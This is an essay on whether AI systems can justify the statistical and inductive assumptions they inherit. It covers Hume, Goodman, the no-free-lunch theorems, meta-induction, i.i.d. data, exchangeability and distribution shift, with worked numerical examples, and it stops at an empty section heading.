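# Should AI Systems Inherit Statistical Assumptions That Their Designers Cannot Justify?

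## Why every learner needs assumptions its data cannot supply

Machine learning systems work out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and then has to sort emails that nobody has marked. Many sorting rules agree on every marked email but disagree about the next one to arrive, so the filter needs some basis other than the examples for choosing among them. An *inductive assumption* is a premise that a learner uses to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, and that the observed cases do not prove.

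Engineers choose some of these assumptions on purpose and pass on others without noticing. They can seldom prove either kind, but the system's conclusions depend on both. Philosophers have argued about this problem since the eighteenth century, and computer scientists gave it a mathematical form in the 1990s. It now also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because some systems have to learn what people want by observing their behaviour.

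In *From Kepler to Newton*, for example, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) simulated planets orbiting a fixed sun, recorded each planet's position at 100 evenly spaced moments, and trained transformers (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) to predict each next position from earlier ones. All the networks learned from the same kind of simulated orbit, but the researchers varied the context length, the number of past positions a network receives as input, from two to 100.

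The researchers used linear probes to find out what the networks had learned. These probes test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity reproduces a given quantity, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. With a context of two, the probes recovered the gravitational force on the planet almost exactly (0.999) and the dimensions of its elliptical orbit less well (about 0.9). With a context of 100, the scores were 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The short-context network had learned something like Newton's account, in which the current force determines the next step, while the long-context network had learned something like Kepler's, which fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues along it.

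Selecting for low prediction error would not have led to the Newtonian network, because longer contexts gave lower error, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with orbits unlike any in its training. Also, a probe shows only that a quantity is present in a network, not that the network computes with it. The researchers chose a context of two positions because they already knew, independently of the orbits, that over short intervals Newton's law requires only the current position and the previous one.

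An *inductive bias* is a learning method's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Without one, no conclusion follows from the data, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* entry notes. *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) introduces the idea with a puzzle in which f(3) is 6 and the reader must find f(4). The answer is 8 if the rule is doubling, 7 if it is adding three, 6 if the output never changes, and any other number under some other function. The researchers then trained neural networks on a single example, a string of 20 *a*'s paired with a string of 40 *b*'s, and tested them on strings of other lengths, repeating this from 100 random starting points. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one symbol at a time, doubled the length in 94 runs. Transformers produced 40 *b*'s whatever the input, in every run.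 When the example was 10 *a*'s and 20 *b*'s, the same LSTM added ten in 95 of 100 runs, although nobody had programmed it to prefer either doubling or adding.

### Hume's circle and Goodman's emeralds

David Hume raised the general problem in 1739 and restated it more briefly in 1748. In his example, people expect a loaf of bread to nourish them because every similar-looking loaf they have eaten has done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs this step as presupposing a Uniformity Principle, which holds that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

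Hume allowed for two kinds of argument that might support that principle. A demonstrative argument, as in geometry, establishes a conclusion whose denial is a contradiction. No such argument will work here, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks like all the others and poisons whoever eats it. That leaves arguments from experience, and the obvious one is that the principle has held up well so far. But inferring that it will continue to hold assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in dispute. Hume wrote in *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding* that such arguments "are founded on the supposition of that resemblance."

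Hume attributed our expectation that bread will nourish us to custom, a habit of mind that repeated experience produces. He did not recommend that anyone give up the expectation, and he thought custom might serve people better than slow reasoning would. Scholars disagree about whether he meant that such inferences are unjustified or only that reasoning does not produce them. Philosophers have proposed many replies to his argument, but a good number have concluded that none succeeds.

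A developer who defends a spam filter by its record on last year's mail, including mail held back from training as a test, is arguing from experience. The test is a good one if next year's mail resembles last year's. Last year's mail cannot show that it will, so using the filter's record to justify that assumption would be circular.

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even if we grant Hume's principle, it does not yield a prediction, because it leaves open *in which respect* the future resembles the past. An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2100, or if it is blue and not observed before 2100. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first observed in 2100 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

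Logic alone cannot show that "green" is a more natural word than "grue", even though "grue" seems rigged because its definition includes a date. Dagli gives the standard argument in an essay on inductive logic. Suppose someone grew up with "grue" as a basic word, along with its partner "bleen" (blue if observed before 2100, green if observed later). For that person, the definition of "green" includes a date: an object is green if it is grue and observed before 2100, or bleen and observed afterwards. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way.

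The problem with the emeralds also arises in records about people, where it can do harm. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, imagine a hiring system trained on twenty years of résumés from a workplace biased against women. Both "women perform worse" and "the people doing the hiring discriminated" fit the record of who got the job, but they lead to different decisions when the firm wants to treat its next applicant fairly. According to Ratti's *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, machine learning therefore depends on both the assumption that nature is uniform and further choices that narrow down which uniformities count. Those choices include how developers prepare the data, which algorithm they pick and how they measure success.

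### The no-free-lunch theorem

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published the mathematical version in the 1990s. It concerns supervised learning, in which a system receives correctly labeled inputs and then has to label new ones. An example adapted from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows how it works.

Suppose someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three features: hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible bowls. Suppose also that the features fully determine the taste, and that the five bowls tried so far were not tasty (N). Each of the three untried bowls could be tasty (T) or not, so there are eight possible outcomes. We can compare a rule that continues the pattern and predicts "not tasty" for all three with a contrarian rule that predicts "tasty"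 for all three.

| True labels of the three untried bowls | Correct answers from "not tasty" | Correct answers from "tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| N N N | 3 | 0 |
| N N T | 2 | 1 |
| N T N | 2 | 1 |
| T N N | 2 | 1 |
| N T T | 1 | 2 |
| T N T | 1 | 2 |
| T T N | 1 | 2 |
| T T T | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other rule gets the same average. For each of the three untried bowls, four of the eight remaining labellings make it tasty and four do not, so any answer is right in half of them, and the rule averages 1.5 correct answers out of three. The five bowls already eaten do not change this. The general theorem extends the result to any finite number of inputs and to labels that are partly random. Averaged evenly over all possible situations, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on inputs outside its training data.

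Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes this point with cross-validation, a standard procedure for choosing among algorithms. The researcher hides part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps whichever does best on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps whichever does worst. Over all possible situations, weighted evenly, it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Wolpert adds that no scientist would use anti-cross-validation, and that nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that justifies rejecting it.

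How much this proves depends on the words "weighted evenly". A *prior* is the set of probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. The table's averages come from a prior that gives all 256 possible labellings of the eight bowls the same probability. This prior favours no labelling, but it also prevents the learner from using the bowls it has seen to predict the next one. After five bad bowls in a row, the chance that the next is bad is still fifty-fifty, and it would be the same after five thousand if there were that many kinds of bowl. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read the even weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to grant it.

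Another prior also has a claim to be even-handed. It gives equal probability to each possible *number* of tasty bowls, from zero to eight, and then divides each number's share equally among the labellings with that number. Dagli works out the smallest case, with two objects and one property, where finding the property in one object raises the probability of finding it in the other from 1/2 to 2/3. For the oatmeal, the same kind of prior gives each untried bowl a 6/7 probability of being not tasty after five bad ones. The pattern-following rule then gets an average of about 2.6 answers out of three correct, and the contrarian about 0.4. Both priors are uniform, one over labellings and the other over the number of tasty bowls, and the results from the five bowls cannot determine which to use.

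Wolpert says he uses the even weighting to compare algorithms and never recommended it as a picture of the world. He also argues that an algorithm cannot be defended just by saying that the real world does not fit the even weighting. The world can depart from evenness in countless ways, and a defender has to show that it departs in a way that suits their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he needed the even weighting to conclude that all algorithms are equivalent. They seem right about this. But a weaker result holds without any weighting. For any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is enough to show that no universal learner free of inductive bias exists.

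### How assumptions get into an AI

Designers write some assumptions directly into the algorithm or the prior. Liu and colleagues mention earlier "AI physicist" programs that recover physical laws from measurements. These programs typically impose strong conditions from the start, such as requiring the law to have few terms or respect certain symmetries. Statisticians do something similar when they write down a prior. Because these assumptions are explicit, critics can find them and object.

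The network's architecture and the training procedure imply other assumptions, which can be much harder to spot. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary motion. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not been trained on, but when they tested how it extrapolated to forces, the forces followed a nonsensical law. Liu and colleagues later traced part of the problem to the data format. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a vocabulary, starting with a random code. Two neighbouring points therefore started out as unrelated as two points on opposite sides of the sun. Training on 20 billion of these "words" only partly corrected this, and a linear probe of the learned codes recovered the true coordinates with a score of about 0.86. The assumption that nearby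 points are unrelated came with a format borrowed from language modelling, and presumably nobody on the team believed it.

Human text and human ratings bring in assumptions that no engineer designed. Developers of a language model usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. They then adjust the model using a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. The reward model normally starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so it already has assumptions from pretraining before it is trained on those choices.

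*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 27 positively worded prompts like this one, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. These differences reversed on 27 negatively worded prompts, which asked for things like the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the rankings reflect each family's preferences.

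Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early on and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between these two families, and a third family, Qwen, still differed after that many. The pretrained models already had the same leaning before any preference training. This is fairly convincing evidence that the leaning comes from pretraining, but it does not show that the pretraining text is the cause, since Llama and Gemma differ in other ways too. One-word answers are also limited evidence of anyone's values.

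Deng and Varzi point out that a developer who wants to predict job performance may have only old performance reviews to work with, and these reflect the habits of the managers who wrote them. A system trained on the reviews treats them as the correct answers.

### Learning what people want

The reward models are part of *value learning*, the attempt to have an AI infer what people want so that they need not spell it out in full. The AI may draw on what people do, what they say, or how they rate things. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward function*, which represents an agent's values by giving each outcome a number for how good it is for that agent. The system then looks for behaviour that scores well on this function. But nobody knows how to write such a function for most of what people care about.

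One form of it, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the approach in 2000. As Christian and colleagues summarise it, its central idea includes the premise that the agent is maximising that reward. If a commuter takes the slow road to work every morning, the premise implies that the commuter likes the slow road, perhaps for the view. Without the premise, the commuter may simply not know about the fast road, since each morning's drive is consistent with both explanations.

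Alignment researchers encountered the old problem of induction here. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what we can infer from behaviour about the values of an agent who, like people, is not fully rational. The same year Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential method for training systems on human comparisons, which led to the reward models described above. In 2020 Christiano considered the priors of machine learning systems in general and treated the choice of a prior as a safety problem in its own right.

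## What could justify an assumption that data cannot prove

Developers who say they cannot justify an assumption may mean only that they have no proof of it. Hume's argument rules out a proof of any inductive assumption, and people get by without proof for nearly everything they believe about the world. Having no evidence is more serious. The team that gave neighbouring positions of a planet unrelated codes had no evidence that nearby points are unrelated, and plenty against it. A developer who assumes that spam changes slowly has a better justification if ten years of archived mail show slow change.

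But even this developer's justification is circular, because the archive is only more experience. Hume's objection applies equally to sensible and foolish assumptions, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Most philosophers who reply to Hume accept something weaker than the justification he asked for, but they disagree about what to accept.

### Circular support

Some philosophers reply that the circle is harmless. An argument is *premise-circular*, and therefore worthless, if its conclusion is already among its premises. It is *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. "Most inductive predictions have come true, so most inductive predictions come true" is rule-circular because it uses induction to support induction, but it isn't premise-circular because its only premise concerns past predictions. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*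 (2019) argues that the important question is whether such an argument could rationally convince an opponent.

The past success of induction cannot justify relying on it, because the same circular argument would support a rival rule. Counter-induction expects the opposite of what has usually happened. It has nearly always failed, so by its own reasoning it should succeed from now on. David Papineau and other defenders of the circular argument concede that it will not persuade a counter-inductivist or a sceptic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they value it as a consistency check on beliefs we already hold. They also point out that deduction has the same limitation, because no deductive argument will persuade someone who refuses to draw deductive conclusions. A forecasting rule with a bad record would fail the consistency check, so a developer who already trusts induction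 learns something when a rule passes.

### Reichenbach's vindication

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but looked in the 1930s for a reason to use induction anyway. He compared someone using induction to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save the patient, but knows that if anything can, an operation can.

Reichenbach's inductive rule uses the proportion observed so far as its estimate of the long-run proportion. If 900 of the first 1,000 emails are spam, the estimate is 90 percent, and each new email adjusts it. If the proportion of spam settles towards a stable value as emails accumulate, the estimate settles there too, because the estimate is the observed proportion. If the proportion never settles, there is no stable value for any method to find. So induction will find stable frequencies if any method does.

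Reichenbach's argument needs no assumption about nature, but it justifies very little. Suppose 90 percent of the first 1,000 emails are spam. His rule puts the long-run share at 90 percent, while a rule that subtracts 800/n from the observed proportion after n emails puts it at 10 percent. After a million emails with the same proportion, the second rule's estimate is 89.92 percent. The two rules converge on the same value, so the argument vindicates both, along with infinitely many others. Reichenbach preferred his own rule partly because it was the easiest to use, but that gives little reason to expect it to make better predictions about next week's emails.

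Prediction can also succeed without a stable frequency. Suppose one spam email arrives, then two genuine ones, then four spam, then eight genuine, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of spam swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every later email. Sterkenburg, in *The meta-inductive justification of induction*, considers this possibility the most destructive objection to Reichenbach's argument.

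Reichenbach looked for methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually. Formal learning theory later extended this approach to more kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies it to Goodman's emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or those first examined after some unknown date are blue. Someone who answers "all green" until a blue emerald turns up will settle on the truth in every case. Someone who always expects the change to come with the next emerald will never settle on "all green", even if it is true.

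The comparison gives the same result in Goodman's vocabulary of "grue" and "bleen", but the result depends on the list of possibilities, and some other lists favour the grue prediction. People who use the better rule also never find out that it has reached the truth, because no number of green emeralds rules out a change tomorrow.

### Meta-induction and its regret bound

Reichenbach noticed that if a clairvoyant existed, we could find out by induction, because the clairvoyant's predictions would have an excellent record. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this remark into a much fuller argument. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), he separates induction about events, such as tomorrow's mail, from *meta-induction*, which is induction about methods of prediction. A meta-inductivist collects the forecasts of every available method, weights each by its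 track record, and predicts the weighted average.

The mathematics comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. Suppose N methods predict T events one at a time, each by naming a number between 0 (it will not happen) and 1 (it will). The error is the distance between that number and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens costs 0.3. All methods start with equal weight, and a method's weight shrinks exponentially as its errors add up. The meta-inductivist's *regret* is its total error minus that of the method that turns out to have been best. With a well-chosen rate of shrinkage, the regret is at most

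√((T/2) × ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 methods and 10,000 rounds, ln N is about 4.605 and T/2 is 5,000. Their product is about 23,026, and its square root is about 152. The meta-inductivist therefore makes at most 152 more errors than the best method, or 1.5 per 100 rounds. The rate that achieves this takes about 6 percent off a method's weight for each full error. Adding methods costs little: with 10,000 of them the limit rises only to about 215.

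Choosing that rate requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. For a rate that adjusts along the way, Schurz gives a looser limit of 1.77 × √(ln N / T) per round, which comes to 3.8 errors per 100 in the same example.

Neither limit assumes anything about the events. A simpler case, which Sterkenburg also works through, shows how this is possible. Suppose each of 100 methods states a probability for every possible next event. Multiplying the probabilities a method gave to the events that occurred gives its probability for the whole sequence. The meta-inductivist starts with a weight of 1/100 on each method, so its own probability for the sequence is the sum of one hundredth of each method's probability. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least one hundredth of the best method's probability. If we penalise forecasts by the negative logarithm of these probabilities, the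 meta-inductivist's total penalty exceeds the best method's by at most ln 100, about 4.6 points, however long the sequence runs and whatever it contains.

Averaging is essential here. Suppose the pool has two methods, one always answering "yes" and the other always "no", and the meta-inductivist has to choose one answer each round. It could be wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while one of the two methods must be right at least 5,000 times. Predicting 0.5 avoids this. A system that needs a definite answer can toss a suitably weighted coin, and the 152 then becomes a limit on the expected number of extra errors. But Schurz points out that this only works if the events do not depend on the toss, which is an assumption about the world after all.

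The guarantee only covers matching the best method in the pool, so if all 100 methods are hopeless, their average is too. Schurz accepts this limitation. He distinguishes *reliability*, which means predicting well, from *optimality*, which means predicting as well as any available method. No argument made before experience could show that a method is reliable, because every method might fail. Even then, a method could be optimal. Anyone who knows of a better method, even clairvoyance, can add it to the pool.

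The bound is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Where every method does equally badly on average, matching the best of them is easy but gains nothing. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, argues that Wolpert's even weighting gives zero probability to all the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. He considers the small regret acceptable because meta-induction does well in orderly worlds and avoids large losses in hostile ones.

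The second step uses meta-induction to support ordinary induction. Scientific methods have so far predicted better than horoscopes or guesswork, so meta-induction favours them. Schurz argues that this is no longer circular, because the case for meta-induction is purely mathematical. Sterkenburg thinks the argument may be as close as anyone can get to justifying induction, but he points out that science must have predicted far better than its rivals for it to work, because many weak methods can together outweigh one strong one. In the example with 100 methods, the best method must make about 76 fewer errors than every rival to hold even half the total weight.

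Sterkenburg also objects that the argument justifies following science only for now, since the meta-inductivist would abandon science if it lost its lead. Schurz replies that all empirical support depends on the evidence to date. He extends the method to predictions about the distant future, but concedes that laws meant to hold for all eternity need something more. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, also questions the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction. *Identification and indetermination in the meta-inductive approach to induction* accepts the mathematical step but still finds significant obstacles. The mathematical step looks much stronger than the step to ordinary induction.

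Meta-induction justifies a way for a developer to combine predictors, but it does not justify the assumptions inside any of them. It also requires someone to score the forecasts against actual outcomes. If those outcomes arrive years late or never, the developer has no track record to use in weighting the predictors.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald start from how engineers use learning algorithms. In the no-free-lunch theorem, an algorithm is a procedure that takes in data and gives out conclusions. But many standard algorithms also need a *model*, which the user supplies to set out the possibilities to consider. In Bayesian learning, the user supplies a prior, and without one the algorithm has no output. Since the assumption comes from the user, it makes little sense to ask whether the algorithm is justified on its own, but we can ask whether it does well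 with whatever model it receives.

Mathematics can justify preferring rules that fit past data. Suppose a spam filter chooses from a million sorting rules by picking the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 10,000 emails already marked as spam or not. If each email is drawn independently from one unchanging source, the chosen rule's expected error rate is at most √(ln 1,000,000 / 20,000), or about 2.6 percentage points, above that of the best of the million. By the same mathematics, picking the rule that makes the most mistakes leads towards the worst one.

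Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a similar result to answer Wolpert about cross-validation. As data accumulate, cross-validation approaches the performance of the best algorithm in a given set of candidates, and anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst. Their result covers errors on all inputs, whereas Wolpert counts only errors on inputs absent from the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the two measures are often nearly the same in practice.

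The guarantee only compares the filter with the best rule on the list, so the filter can still be inaccurate. If the best of the million rules mislabels 40 percent of emails, the filter may mislabel nearly 43 percent and still meet the guarantee. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the same limit, allowing a justification relative to a model but no "absolute" justification for any model. The assumption that emails are drawn independently from one source also needs its own defence.

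Some philosophers think that defending assumptions one at a time improves on Hume's position. Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption every inductive inference needs. Only the second claim makes the justification circular. If Sober is right, the spam developer can use evidence about how spammers work to defend the claim that spam changes slowly, and then defend the assumptions behind that evidence with something else. This replaces the circle with a regress, but each step is at least a specific claim that someone could investigate. It is far from clear that this defeats the sceptic, because the regress has no obvious end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the regress soon leads outside machine learning and back to Hume's original problem.

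The approach works best when somebody has written the model down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that method and model are much harder to tell apart in deep learning, which trains large neural networks, so there may be no stated assumption to defend.

### Premises held without argument

If the regress has to stop somewhere, perhaps it can stop at premises that need no argument. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some fundamental principles to the hinges of a door, because they have to stay in place for inquiry to proceed. In 2004, Crispin Wright developed the idea into a theory of *entitlement*, a right to rely on a proposition without having an argument for it. On his theory, people are entitled to rely on the uniformity of nature.

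P. F. Strawson had gone further in 1952. He held that being reasonable partly means matching the strength of one's beliefs to the inductive evidence, so asking whether induction in general is reasonable is like asking whether a country's whole legal system is legal. But Strawson allowed that whether induction will keep working is a separate question of fact, and this seems to be the question that worried Hume. Wesley Salmon made the related complaint that accepting unprovable postulates makes scientific method "a matter of faith".

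Being entitled to assume that nature is uniform is also not enough for a developer. Goodman's emerald example showed that predictions require more specific assumptions, such as that spam changes slowly, and it is hard to see how anyone could be entitled to those without evidence.

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, applies the idea of hinges to alignment research. He argues that since nobody can reliably assess how likely hinges are to be true, researchers should prefer those that do the least harm if false. By harm he means mistakenly believing that a design for a highly capable AI is safe, which he considers far worse than rejecting a safe design. He would therefore leave open whether moral facts exist. A system built to settle conflicts between people's values by discovering moral facts could settle them in ways nobody wants if there are no such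 facts.

Worley's harm test was supposed to replace judgements of likelihood, but his other example shows how hard they are to leave out. Going by harm alone, he would assume that future AI systems have no minds, because alignment methods that do not rely on a mind work either way. But he recommends assuming that they do have minds, because he thinks methods that ignore minds are unlikely to succeed.

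### Reliable systems with indefensible premises

Suppose a program that reads chest scans has matched the eventual diagnosis in 98% of cases for five years, but nobody, not even its developers, can defend the assumptions it uses to generalize from old scans to new ones. Philosophers disagree about whether its conclusions are justified.

*Reliabilists* hold that a conclusion is justified if the process behind it reliably leads to true conclusions, whether or not anyone can show that it does. James Van Cleve applied this to induction in 1984, arguing that a person who applies a reliable inductive rule to justified premises reaches justified conclusions without first having to establish that the rule is reliable. On this view, the developers' lack of justification does not pass to the program. Its conclusions are justified if it is reliable, even if its developers cannot defend its premises,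 and unjustified if it is unreliable for the patients it is now used on, however carefully the developers chose those premises.

*Internalists* hold that a belief is justified only by reasons available to whoever holds it. Laurence BonJour, for example, requires a reason to think that the conclusion is likely to be true. On this view, the system does inherit its developers' lack of justification, unless someone finds a reason that the developers did not have. The five-year record could be such a reason, including for a system able to examine its own record. But it counts as a reason only for someone who already accepts induction, so an internalist who relies on it needs one of the replies to Hume.

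The record is evidence about the program's answers on scans like those it has already read. It is much weaker evidence for the program's premises, because a program with different premises could have given the same answers on all those scans and a different answer on the first scan from a new machine.

For a hospital deciding whether to use the program, reliabilism gives only a conditional answer, that the conclusions are justified if the program is dependable for the next patients. To find out whether it is, the hospital needs the kind of evidence that internalists already require. If the hospital replaces its scanner, a reliabilist will say that whether the program's conclusions are still justified depends on whether it is reliable on the new images, which nobody has checked. An internalist will say that the conclusions are unjustified until the hospital has some reason to think the program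 works on those images. Either way, the hospital should test the program on the new scanner before relying on it.

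## Independent, identically distributed data

The hospital with a new scanner has five years of results from the old one. To use those results as evidence about the next patient, it has to assume that the old and new images come from the same source. The usual form of this assumption is that the data are "independent and identically distributed", or *i.i.d.* Most guarantees in machine learning depend on it, including the earlier one about picking a spam filter from a million rules.

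"Identically distributed" means every case comes from one source with unchanging probabilities. "Independent" means knowing one case doesn't change the probabilities for another. Data can meet one condition without the other. If the hospital picks one patient at random and scans that patient ten times, the images are identically distributed but not independent. If it scans a different random patient each day and recalibrates the machine halfway through, the images are independent but not identically distributed.

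The first half gives "the error rate on new cases" a meaning. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* defines a rule's *true risk* as the probability that it mislabels a new case from the source. If the source keeps changing, there is no single probability to estimate. Independence then makes the error rate on a sample a good guide to the true risk, because lucky and unlucky cases tend to cancel out. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding worked out how good a guide in 1963. For a rule that nobody chose by looking at the *n* test cases,

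P(|sample error rate − true risk| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.043, the right-hand side is about 0.05. So there is at least a 95% chance that a filter's error rate on 1,000 fresh emails will fall within 4.3 percentage points of its true risk. If the filter gets 80 of them wrong, its engineer can report an error rate between 3.7% and 12.3%. With 10,000 emails, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points. The formula doesn't depend on the source of the emails, so the engineer needs to know only that the source stays the same.

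The margin grows if the engineer also uses the test emails to choose the filter. With the same 1,000 emails, the margin must be 9.4 points to cover a million candidate rules at once. The 95% describes the procedure before the emails arrive. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out that concluding that this particular filter's true risk is probably near 8% takes a further step of reasoning.

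### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A weaker assumption, exchangeability, is often enough. A sequence is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it has the same probability, so the order in which cases arrive carries no information. For three emails, spam-spam-genuine must be as likely as genuine-spam-spam.

Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70%. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. The order of the tosses carries no information, but for a person who doesn't know which coin it is, the tosses are not independent. A first head makes the 70% coin more likely and raises the probability of a second head from 50% to 58%.

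For a person who does know the coin, the tosses are i.i.d. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures has this structure. There is always some distribution μ over possible success rates θ such that any particular sequence of *n* results with *k* successes has the probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

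In the example, μ puts half its weight on 0.3 and half on 0.7, so the probability of two heads is the average of 0.09 and 0.49, or 0.29. The theorem requires an infinite sequence, and *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) stresses that the gap between the two assumptions matters for finite data. For example, if someone shuffles one red and one black card and deals both, either order is equally likely, but the first card determines the second, which no mixture of coins can reproduce.

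De Finetti was a subjectivist, meaning he took probabilities to be degrees of belief. He thought there was no unknown true rate of spam, but the theorem let him use the mathematics of rates anyway. People only have to decide whether they would bet the same way on every ordering. If they would, their beliefs match those of someone who thinks there is a fixed but unknown rate and has μ as a prior over it. Subjectivists therefore thought they had replaced a claim about the world, that a constant rate exists, with one that people could check by examining their own beliefs.

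This avoids the commitment to unknown true rates, but it makes predictions no easier to justify. Both priors in the oatmeal example are exchangeable. In one, μ puts all its weight on 1/2, so the bowls already eaten don't change the predictions; in the other, μ is uniform, so they do. Exchangeability doesn't determine which prior to use. It also rules out any trend in advance, though the world may contain one whatever a person believes.

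The uniform μ gives a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A learner could use this rule to predict whether a courier's next delivery will be on time. After 900 punctual deliveries out of 1,000, it predicts 901/1,002, or about 90%. The courier then loses a warehouse, and the true rate falls to 20%. After 100 more deliveries, 20 of them punctual, the learner predicts 921/1,102, or about 84%. If the true rate stays at 20%, the prediction takes more than 1,300 deliveries after the change to drop below 50%, and about 13,000 to come within five percentage points of the true rate.

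Anyone reading the record in order would notice the collapse in punctuality. If order carried no information, the last 100 deliveries should include about 84 of the 920 punctual ones, but they include only 20. The learner cannot use the order, because its prior gives no probability to a changing rate and its rule uses only the totals. A learner that applied the same rule to only the latest 100 deliveries would predict about 21%. With a steady courier, however, it would discard good evidence, and its estimates would typically be off by about three percentage points instead of one. Which learner is better depends on how often couriers lose warehouses, which the developer also has to make an assumption about.

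### A changing world

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the source of a system's training cases and the source of the cases it meets in use. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, distinguish three kinds. A spam filter can easily encounter all of them. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answers to them do not, as when more of the mail is in Spanish. In *label shift*, the proportions of the correct answers change, as when spam goes from half of the mail to most of it. In *concept drift*, the correct answer for the same input changes, as when a user subscribes to a newsletter that used to be junk.

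Holzinger and Colletti measured how much accuracy falls on pictures taken after the training period, using 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. For each of a series of cutoff years, they trained networks on all the pictures up to that year to tell male from female portraits. They then tested the networks on held-out pictures from the same period and on pictures from later years. The best convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small patches of the image, averaged about 93% accuracy within the training period and 79% on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images was less accurate in both tests, but its accuracy fell less, from about 69% to 62%.

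They conclude that a strong inductive bias helps a network find the details that best separate the classes in a given period, and that these details become outdated fastest. The portrait results fit that explanation well, but the networks also differed in size, so the effect of the bias is harder to isolate. When the same researchers tested models that sorted scientific abstracts by subject, most lost only about three points on abstracts from later years.

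A falling score can also have several causes. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that later data may be harder, or that a model may be adapting late rather than failing to generalise. The usual metrics do not show which of these is the cause.

Chatbots depend on the same assumption when developers train them on past users' requests. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024 and grouped them by time, type of user and region. They trained 81 small language models on some groups and tested them on others, in 192 combinations. They compared each model with a version whose training data included requests of the same kind as the test group's, with GPT-4o judging which answer was better.

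| What differed between training and test | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 88% | 2% |
| Region | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. These figures show how often matching training data gave a better answer, so a model that lost may still have answered acceptably. The rows are also hard to compare. By the researchers' main measure, requests differed less between types of user than over time, yet losses were twice as frequent in the tests between types of user. One likely reason is that in the tests over time, both models had trained on data from many of the same earlier months.

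### Cases that depend on one another

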